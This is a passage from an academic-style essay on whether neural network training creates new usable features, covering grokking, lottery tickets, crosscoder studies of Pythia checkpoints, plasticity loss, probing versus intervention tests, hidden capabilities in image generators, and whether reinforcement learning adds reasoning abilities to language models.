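Kumar and colleagues also use a measure, computable before training, of how well the starting kernel aligns with the correct answers. Alignment is high when inputs with similar answers already have similar slopes. A network can do well with its existing features when alignment is high, but needs new ones when it is low.

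These measures reveal little about which features a network has formed. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the lazy-rich split is too coarse, because different architectures and training procedures can produce different kinds of feature learning that all count as rich. A large change in similarities also doesn't show that a network has gained a concept, since the network may have lost one instead.

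### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

Some networks appear to move from one regime to the other during a single training run. In grokking, a network soon does well on its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later begins to generalise, often suddenly. Researchers first described it in 2022, often using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In Lyle and colleagues' version, the clock has 117 hours. The network trains on a fifth of the 13,689 pairs of numbers and usually gets nearly all of those right within a thousand steps, but it may take far longer to get the rest right.

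Kumar and colleagues proposed that such a network first fits the training examples lazily, using the features it started with, and generalises only once it has learned better ones. They studied a task in which the correct answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this task, whereas a rich network, which learns features, needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. When the number of examples is between these two, a network can generalise only if it learns features, so a delay in learning them delays generalisation.

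To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant, as in the example with two weights. A larger constant made training lazier and the delay longer, while a small one removed the delay. The same adjustment removed grokking from a network that classified handwritten digits and from a small transformer that learned modular addition. Earlier explanations attributed grokking to gradually shrinking weights, but Kumar and colleagues produced it in networks whose weights grew.

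Another experiment changed only the correct answers, keeping the inputs and architecture the same. When the answers matched the starting features well, the network generalised at once. When the match was poor, it grokked, and when the match was worse still, it never generalised from that amount of data. So whether a network needs new features depends on the task as well as the network. In the squaring task, networks whose starting features suited the task less well ended with lower error on new examples, because they had to learn better features.

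Later work weakens the idea that the sudden jump is important in itself. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poorly chosen starting point, which keeps the network in the lazy regime for too long. An engineer can avoid the delay by starting the network in the rich regime. Lyle and colleagues showed that they could also control when the jump happens. They trained networks with a step size too small for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then increased it. Increasing it to 0.01 changed the features and led to grokking, while increasing it to 0.001 did neither. But changing the features was not always enough, because a network can move from one set of features that generalises badly to another. When they added layer normalisation, a common network component, large steps alone no longer produced grokking.

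### Lottery tickets and random subnetworks

The opposing account holds that a large random network already contains most of what training will use. Its best-known version is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They found that a random network often contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original starting weights, to perform about as well as the whole network. Other researchers later found subnetworks that performed well without any change to their weights, by choosing only which connections to keep.

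Frankle and Carbin's result shows that some starting points are better than others, but not that the features were there from the start, because the subnetwork still has to be trained. The later result is a better case for selection, but the search needs information from examples to find the right subnetwork. A network with 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, so singling one out can take up to 1,000 bits. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure of concept possession, the random network may therefore possess very little of the function that the search finds in it.

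Second, removing connections can create a feature. The unit described earlier adds 0.4 times shape to 0.9 times colour. If the search deletes the connection from colour, the unit responds to shape alone. No unit did so before, and no weight has changed.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced both selection and construction in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 middle units to add on a 23-hour clock. Each unit has 23 input weights, one per number. Before training, these weights are a random mixture of 11 cosine waves, which range from one to 11 cycles around the clock. After training, they follow only one of these waves.

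For a simplified version of the network with small starting weights, He and colleagues proved that the waves compete within each unit. A wave's growth depends on its initial size and on how well its position in the unit's input weights matches its position in the output weights. A wave that starts out larger and better matched than its rivals grows much faster and eventually dominates the unit. One could therefore predict from the starting weights which wave each unit would end up with.

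Any 23 numbers are the sum of a constant and 11 such waves, so finding a wave in a unit's starting weights is little evidence that training selects existing features. Training removes the other waves from the unit and aligns its input and output weights. Each unit gives a noisy answer, and the noise cancels only across many units with different waves and positions. In a wide network every wave ends up in some unit, so the random starting weights affect where each wave goes more than which waves the network has.

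He and colleagues also held back a quarter of the pairs from training and followed a network through grokking. While the network memorised the training pairs, all the waves in each unit grew, but at different rates. Then weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, removed the losing waves, and the error on new pairs fell sharply. A final, slower stage brought accuracy close to perfect. The jump in accuracy is a poor guide to when the features began to form, because the winning waves were already growing during memorisation.

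### When features appear in language models

Researchers don't know in advance which features a language model will have, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions in activation space, called a dictionary. It approximates each of the model's activations as a sum of a few of these directions. Many entries respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. To follow features through training, researchers use a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points. Each entry has a separate direction for each checkpoint. If an entry does not help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the crosscoder shrinks its direction there to almost zero.

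Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The checkpoints are copies that the models' developers published from throughout training, from step 0, when the weights are random, to step 143,000. Most entries fell into two groups. Some were present in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints.

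Simple features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the preceding word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the same text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, those that another language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, although the correlation was moderate (0.31).

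The models' loss also fell quickly in the early steps, before these features formed. Ge and colleagues found that the models were then mainly learning how often each word fragment occurs and which fragments follow which. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* supports the importance of such statistics. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, a word's frequency, its probability given the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour. Learning that "the" is common is like the forecaster learning that rain is common, and the forecaster can do that by changing only an output constant. The early phase therefore looks more like ordinary learning than awareness growth.

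In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when features start to affect what a model does. They studied three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance after training on 128 million tokens (word fragments) to above 90% after 4 billion. They chose checkpoints around such changes and trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on each model's middle layer.

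For each entry, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the entry were set to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for all the checkpoints they were comparing:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints)

The table gives the shares for four of Pythia's features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
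|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied heavily on particular words and fragments early in training, and more on grammatical categories later. Features continued to gain and lose influence long after accuracy had levelled off. The timing in the two studies also matches. Pythia's 143,000 steps cover 286 billion tokens, so step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion, in the middle of the rise in accuracy. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) likewise reports that features in several subject areas appear only after a certain amount of training, and only in models above a certain size.

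In BLOOM, features that served several languages replaced some that had served only one. The most influential features for different languages overlapped more at the end of training than at the middle checkpoint, although accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. This merging of features is an awkward case for extending de Canson's account to networks. If a model can already pick out English relative pronouns and French ones, then under orthodox Bayesianism it already has the proposition "English or French relative pronoun", and merging the two adds nothing. But a single feature for both can still be a gain by the standard of usable information.

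These studies suggest that training creates new features, though not every feature arises this way. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model existed from the start. Early layers respond mainly to single tokens, which random weights already keep apart. They also found that most features turned almost at right angles to their old directions around step 1,000. This is weaker evidence of new features, because a rotation of the whole activation space could do the same without creating any new distinctions. The better evidence is that the later features were weak or missing beforehand and that removing a few tens of them disrupted the model's performance.

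### Whether the dictionary missed a feature that was there

A feature could be missing from an early dictionary because the network lacked it or because the tool failed to find it. Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from early checkpoints are harder for people to interpret. The shares in the table also measure influence on one task. Prepositions have a share of zero after 1 billion tokens, but the model may have detected them without using them to choose a verb.

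Dictionaries can miss features even in a fully trained model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered features that vary continuously, such as position on a circle. An autoencoder can represent the circle with a few dictionary entries, but using dozens, each for a small arc, may reduce its error slightly. If the circle comes up often enough, adding another entry for it may reduce the error more than adding the first entry for a rare feature. In one simulation, an autoencoder with room for 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

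Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether this happens in real networks. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, which may be more realistic, the autoencoders soon stopped adding entries. Still, their result means a missing entry is weak evidence of a missing feature, especially if the feature is rare.

For each entry in one of their smaller dictionaries, Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the entry would be active. The classifier's error tended to be higher where the entry's direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. Since features that were weak in the dictionary were also hard to detect by a separate method, it is unlikely that the crosscoder missed features that were easy to read all along. A feature could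 still have been encoded in some more complicated way, but if such encodings count, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that even a random network may contain almost everything.

A dictionary may also concentrate on the wrong things. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared what it takes to rebuild a model's activations with what it takes to preserve its predictions. They split activations into components at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven language models. They then learned how much of each component to keep, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a penalty for keeping too much. Finally, they put the reduced activations back into the model and ran the remaining layers.

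The settings kept 73% of the possible total when the aim was to rebuild the activations and 6.6% when it was to preserve the model's own predictions, where accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. These figures are medians over all the models. The activations that preserved the predictions were barely closer to the originals than the average activation would have been. Autoencoders and crosscoders learn by rebuilding activations, so they may devote much of their dictionary to material the model hardly uses, and an important feature may contribute little to the activations.

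Bernas and colleagues also tested whether components from earlier checkpoints could replace the final model's activations after a learned conversion. They kept 29% of the possible total, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This might suggest that the final features existed in some form earlier, but the median includes late checkpoints as well as early ones, and the conversion may have supplied part of what was missing, much as Hermann and Lampinen's decoders did.

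A convincing case that training created a feature would combine three tests. Early in training, the dictionary should lack the feature, a simple classifier should fail to find it, and interventions should show that the model does not use it. Later in training, all three tests should give the opposite result. The Pythia studies come close to this for middle-layer features. They support the claim that the concept-forming view needs, which is that training makes many previously unusable features usable. They can't show that the information was absent early on, but the view does not require that.

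### Loss of plasticity

Training can also make it harder for a network to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. Researchers noticed this effect, called loss of plasticity, more than two decades ago. By 2024 they had found it in many kinds of network, usually small ones trained on a series of artificial tasks. Larger networks tended to stay able to learn for longer.

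Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

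At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models, and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula for when it starts, where P is the number of weights and T counts the 5-billion-token blocks of training:

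T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the time before the decline starts by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that the decline starts after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to a model three times larger than any trained in these experiments, but it fits an earlier finding that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. The measured effect was fairly small. A model that has begun to lose plasticity learns new material more slowly, but it may still learn it.

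*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data change gradually. But abrupt changes are not the whole cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw the loss in three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. In the largest of the three, it took longer to cancel out the early benefit. They found no single change inside the networks that matched the decline in every model, though weights tended to grow, and in one layer of one model more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive.

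Loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes slower to learn as it trains, is hard to explain if training only adjusts the weight given to fixed features. In a perfectly lazy network trained by gradient descent on squared error, the kernel determines how fast each part of the error shrinks. The kernel never changes, so the network would learn at the same rate however long it had already trained. A network that becomes slower to learn has therefore changed in more than how it weights its features.

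Loss of plasticity also complicates the idea of a latent hypothesis space. A model that has lost plasticity keeps its original architecture and learning rule, and some setting of its weights would still handle Vietnamese well, but the model needs more training than before to reach such a setting. If awareness growth in a network means forming new usable concepts, two networks with the same latent space can differ in how readily their awareness grows.

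The decline may be reversible. Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on a tenth, half or all of a set of pictures, and then on the full set. Networks that start with only part of the data often generalise worse, because the features they learned early interfere with later learning. When the researchers kept the weights from growing and raised the step size again for the second stage, the networks reached the same accuracy however much data they had started with. Measures of feature change rose with the step size, so the networks appear to have replaced some of their old features. The method was less reliable in some video games, where training is less stable. Agents trained with repeated increases in step size became erratic, and they did better when the researchers stopped the increases partway through training.

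## Whether a network can represent a concept it cannot use

Training makes new features readable, but a readable feature may have no effect on what a network does. On the concept-forming view, awareness grows only when a concept becomes usable. If a network could use everything it represented, this requirement would exclude nothing the network represents, and a random network that keeps all its inputs distinct would again count as aware of everything. The view therefore needs cases in which a network represents a concept it can't yet use, and a way to tell when the network starts to use it.

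### Four tests of access

One can test a network's access to a concept in at least four ways:

- **Decoding:** a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can tell whether the concept applies.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations that encode the concept changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.
- **Elicitation:** some prompt gets the network to use the concept.
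- **Unprompted use:** the network uses the concept when a task calls for it, without hints or special prompts.

The last two tests also apply to people. The tenant who has never considered that the owner might sell her flat would understand the idea at once if a friend raised it, so she passes the elicitation test. But she leaves the sale out when she decides by herself, so she fails the test of unprompted use. Steele and Stefánsson count her as unaware because she could not factor the sale into her decision without further reflection, so their standard is closest to unprompted use.

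*RepProbe* (2026) gives a clear example of a network that passes the decoding test but fails in ordinary use. It tests models that answer questions about videos by asking them how many times an action occurs. A probe read the count from the model's last layer far more accurately than the model reported it. The probe was no more powerful than the model's own output step, because both apply a linear map to the same activations. The output step could have used the count with different weights. Training gave the probe suitable weights, much as it did for Hermann and Lampinen's colour decoder.

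Decoding is weak evidence by itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed by detecting a correlated feature instead of the intended one. For example, a probe for adverbs might detect words that end in "-ly". *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) accepts probe results as evidence of when information appears in a model, but requires successful interventions before treating them as evidence of anything more.

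### Concepts that probes find and the output does not need

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) directly compares decoding with intervention. It bases its tests on Fodor's (1998) conditions for counting as a concept. One condition is that concepts act as causes, so removing a concept should change what the system does.

Lovering and Pavlick's pictures showed groups of shapes that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), outline (rectangle, oval or polygon) and edge (clean or fuzzy). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a made-up name. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal group of ovals with clean edges. For each of five image networks, they trained a linear classifier to name the class from the network's final activations. The classifiers were correct about 98% of the time.

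They then trained separate probes for layout, outline and edge. The probes also worked on classes left out of their training, with around 75% accuracy even when each concept had appeared in only one class. They then found the direction in activation space that best separated the layouts, and removed the variation in the activations along it. After that, the layout probe mostly did no better than chance, while the outline and edge probes mostly still worked. The networks therefore had three separate concepts by the decoding test.

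If the naming classifier relied on the same layout concept, then after the flattening it should have confused a "dax" with a "slup", which differs only in layout. It should have got the layout right about a third of the time, but it did far better for every network. So the classifier was getting layout information that the flattening had not removed.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may also represent combinations such as "horizontal ovals" as separate concepts, and that the classifier may rely on these. They also suggest that the removal method may be at fault, since it removes only linear information and the main results come from removing a single direction. Removing more directions damaged all the concepts at once. Another check was inconclusive. Classifiers could name a class only at layers where its component concepts were readable, as one would expect if the network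 builds "dax" from its parts. But on individual pictures, the naming classifier and the probes mostly made different mistakes until the final layer.

The experiment shows that a probe can find a concept in one part of a network's activations while the output depends on another part. It does not prove that the networks failed to use these concepts.

### Hidden capabilities in image generators

An intervention can also bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each generator took numbers specifying colour and size instead of a written prompt. The researchers then requested small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures.

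They tracked each generator's progress in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. A separate classifier judged how blue and how small the generated circles were. If a generator was asked for small blue circles but nearly all the circles it produced were small and red, its point would lie close to the corner for small red circles. The points from successive checkpoints form a path.

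The paths first headed towards a familiar class. The concept signal, which is how much the picture changes when the concept changes, determined which one. If red and blue contrasted strongly, the generator learned colour first and drew large blue circles. If the sizes differed more, it drew small red circles. The paths later turned sharply towards small blue circles.

Park and colleagues suspected that the generator could already vary colour and size separately at the turn, although its pictures were still wrong. They took one setting, trained five generators from different random starts, and tested checkpoints in three ways:

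- An ordinary prompt specified the colour and size as in training.
- An exaggerated prompt asked for a stronger blue than usual, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.
- An intervention changed the generator's internal encoding of the request, h, by adding some of the direction for "blue" and subtracting some of the direction for "large":

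h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

The intervention and the exaggerated prompts worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in others.

Park and colleagues concluded that the generator learns in two phases, first learning to manipulate the concepts and then learning to connect ordinary requests to them. To check this, they took the part of a fully trained generator that encodes requests and put it into earlier checkpoints. In cases where the fully trained generator responded correctly to ordinary prompts, the modified checkpoints began to do so at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. So the rest of the network could manipulate the concepts before the request encoder had learned to connect ordinary requests to them.

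The researchers tried several values of α and β, and for the exaggerated prompts they reported the best of five colour settings. This search might have produced some of the ability they found, but not all of it, because the same search found nothing at earlier checkpoints.

The gap can be much longer with realistic pictures. Park and colleagues trained a generator on photographs of celebrities' faces, leaving out women with hats. Interventions began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still had not done so after two million. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic pictures, and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

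"Small blue circle" is also a new combination of old concepts. Under orthodox Bayesianism, an agent that entertains "small" and "blue" already entertains "small and blue", so learning to draw the combination would not be awareness growth. A better candidate for awareness growth is the earlier change, when the generator stops treating the three training classes as wholes and becomes able to vary colour without changing size.

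Later work has found similar gaps in language models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect that researchers earlier inserted a concept into their activations. Signs of this detection can appear in the middle layers or in the answer probabilities even when the model's output does not show them, and they depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The paper suggests that other abilities could be hidden in the same way, but does not claim that this is common.

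*Latent learning* (2025) distinguishes between what a model can produce when asked and what it uses unprompted. Its model was trained on codebooks, which pair symbols with codes, and on messages encoded with them. Some pairs appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an encoded message. The model could recite these pairs when asked for the definition, and could apply them when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it failed to encode new messages made up of those symbols. Like the tenant, the model had the information but didn't use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models can have similar trouble with representations they form while reading a prompt.

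### What pass@k measures

The same distinction underlies a dispute about fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. This raises scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or brings out ones it already had.

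Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n attempts, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

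where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@1 is 0.2, the ordinary success rate.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its chance of solving each within 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from about 92% to 50%.

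Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows results, in per cent, for a model with 7 billion weights on a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
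| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They found that base models (the models before reinforcement learning) overtook the trained ones when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. This held in several model families, and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with repeated attempts, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

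The drop at large k did not occur on an easier set of mathematics problems. There, six training algorithms all raised pass@256 above the base model's 96.2%, but by at most 1.2 percentage points, while pass@1 roughly doubled.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. On the only two problems they checked for this, the base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

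On this account, reinforcement learning resembles conditionalization. Suppose the base model uses one correct method 1% of the time, another 3% of the time, and fails otherwise. Conditionalizing on success would raise these figures to 25% and 75%, keeping their ratio the same and adding no new method. But conditionalization would never make a solvable problem unsolvable. Since pass@256 fell, training must also have removed some solutions or made them too rare to find in 256 attempts.

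### Whether a rare success shows an ability

Pass@k is a lenient form of the elicitation test. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would find a correct solution if k were large enough. With unlimited attempts, the test would therefore lead back to the fixed-space view. The measure is informative only because 256 or 1,024 attempts are few compared with the number of possible texts.

The measure also relies on a checker outside the model to pick out the successful attempt. Deigan points out that a lucky success does not show an ability. Similarly, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts, and cannot tell which attempt succeeded, may not have the ability to solve it. The sound derivations are evidence that the model's successes were more than luck, but they do not show that it could find those solutions when needed.

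Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the model in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained one sparse autoencoder on a small language model's activations, taken before reinforcement learning and at a series of checkpoints during it. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary kept the same direction throughout, so they could see which entries became more active.

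The entries that gained most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Much of the improvement was in formatting. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular wrapper, and the share of answers that were both correct and correctly wrapped rose from 5% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of formatting rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened directions to the base model's activations raised the share of correct, correctly wrapped answers to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached by training.

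Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 30% to 40.8% when answers were scored regardless of formatting. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model began to solve after reinforcement learning and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model solved all 29, succeeding on 23.5% of attempts.

A group of features also seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. But strengthening them in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, while reinforcement learning had raised it by about 34. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. A model may therefore represent what it needs for a calculation but still fail because it doesn't keep using that representation.

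Prompting could replace some of the training but not all. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on the school-level problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76%. On harder problems, examples raised accuracy from 36% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. The result of the elicitation test thus depends on the task and the prompt.

Du and colleagues' dictionary left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed new features. The abstract describes a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but the evidence on mathematics mostly concerns features the network already had.

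### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities

Du and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others, for the opposing claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, including 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% in mathematics. Higher average scores alone do not show that a model can solve new problems, because a model that only finds its old solutions more reliably will also score higher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states a stricter criterion, which is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

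The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine old skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double its last letter, so applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tac", then "tacc". After reinforcement learning, the model could carry out combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two operations. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects.

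Such a result is more convincing when researchers know exactly what the pretraining data contained. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions instead brought quick improvement that then levelled off. Because the pretrained model solved the new problems rarely rather than never, one could still argue that it already had the solutions, but this would mean counting solutions that even a very large number of attempts would seldom find.

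Other studies found the same kind of extension. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve longer puzzles and find solutions with structures it had not seen, although some deeply nested structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depended on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems.

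Some results suggest the opposite. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, models taught both directions learned to choose between them, while models taught only one extended it to longer problems but made essentially no progress on problems suited to the other.

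Differences in the training problems explain part of this disagreement. *OMEGA* left out every training example that required both skills, whereas *Composition-RL* rewarded models for solving combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them, while training on combinations also improves the separate skills. Ordinary reinforcement learning also tends to stay close to what a model can already do, because a model gets no reward to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail. Those are the problems that most need a new approach.

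As of 2026, the evidence is mixed. Short training on problems that a model can sometimes solve mostly makes it solve them more often, but training that rewards combinations can produce methods that the earlier model almost never used. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights and the training methods of early 2025, so their results do not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

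### What chat training adds

Developers also fine-tune models to hold conversations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, rather than a series of checkpoints. Earlier researchers had found entries whose direction for the base model had almost no length, and suggested that chat training had introduced the concepts those entries represent.

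Minder and colleagues showed that a standard crosscoder can produce such entries by mistake. Its training penalises long directions, so it may shrink a base direction to zero even though the base model still represents the concept weakly. It may also use several other entries to describe the same concept in the base model.

To detect these errors, they calculated how much of an entry's chat direction best helps rebuild each model's activations. If the best multiplier is 1.0 for the chat model and 0.9 for the base model, the base-to-chat ratio is 0.9 and the concept is almost as present in the base model. A ratio near zero suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only entries in the standard crosscoder failed this check. A crosscoder that limits the number of active entries, without penalising their length, largely avoided the problem.

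The entries that passed were often easy to interpret. Some responded to false statements by the user, others to questions about the model's feelings or to requests it should refuse. To test whether the entries affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine word fragments they measured in each reply, the most chat-specific half of the entries closed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, compared with 6% for the other half.

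So these features pass the decoding and intervention tests in the chat model, but it is less clear whether chat training created them. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond in different situations. About 40% of the chat-only entries responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. For example, a base model might already represent falsehood, and chat training might only make that feature active where a reply begins. Chat training would then resemble Park and colleagues' second phase, in which the generator learned to connect ordinary requests to concepts it could already manipulate.

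### How the verdict depends on the test

The table compares access at a particular stage in several of these experiments.

| Concept or ability | Evidence of access | Where access is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions in a video | A probe reads it | The model's own answers are often wrong |
| Layout of shapes | A probe reads it | Removing it does not affect naming as expected |
| Small blue circles, around step 7,000 | Interventions and exaggerated prompts work | Ordinary prompts fail |
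| Codebook pairs never used in messages | The model applies them with the definition in view | It fails without the definition |
| Many hard mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning | One of 256 attempts succeeds | A single attempt usually fails |
| Combined rewriting problems, before reinforcement learning | Success is rare even with very many attempts | A single attempt almost always fails |

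The answer depends on the test because each test does a different part of the work for the network. In a decoding test, the researcher supplies labelled examples, and in an intervention, the direction to change. A prompt may contain a definition or a worked example, and pass@k provides repeated attempts and a checker. Only unprompted use requires the network to do all of this itself.

By the decoding test, awareness grows when a concept becomes readable, so most growth would come in pretraining, and reinforcement learning would often add little. By the intervention test, Park and colleagues' generators became able to vary colour and size separately at about step 6,000. By the test of unprompted use, they gained this ability 2,000 steps later in some runs and never in others. If elicitation with 256 attempts counts, reinforcement learning gave Yue and colleagues' models almost no new awareness,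 but training on combined tasks may have given other models some. If only unprompted use counts, both kinds of training can increase awareness.

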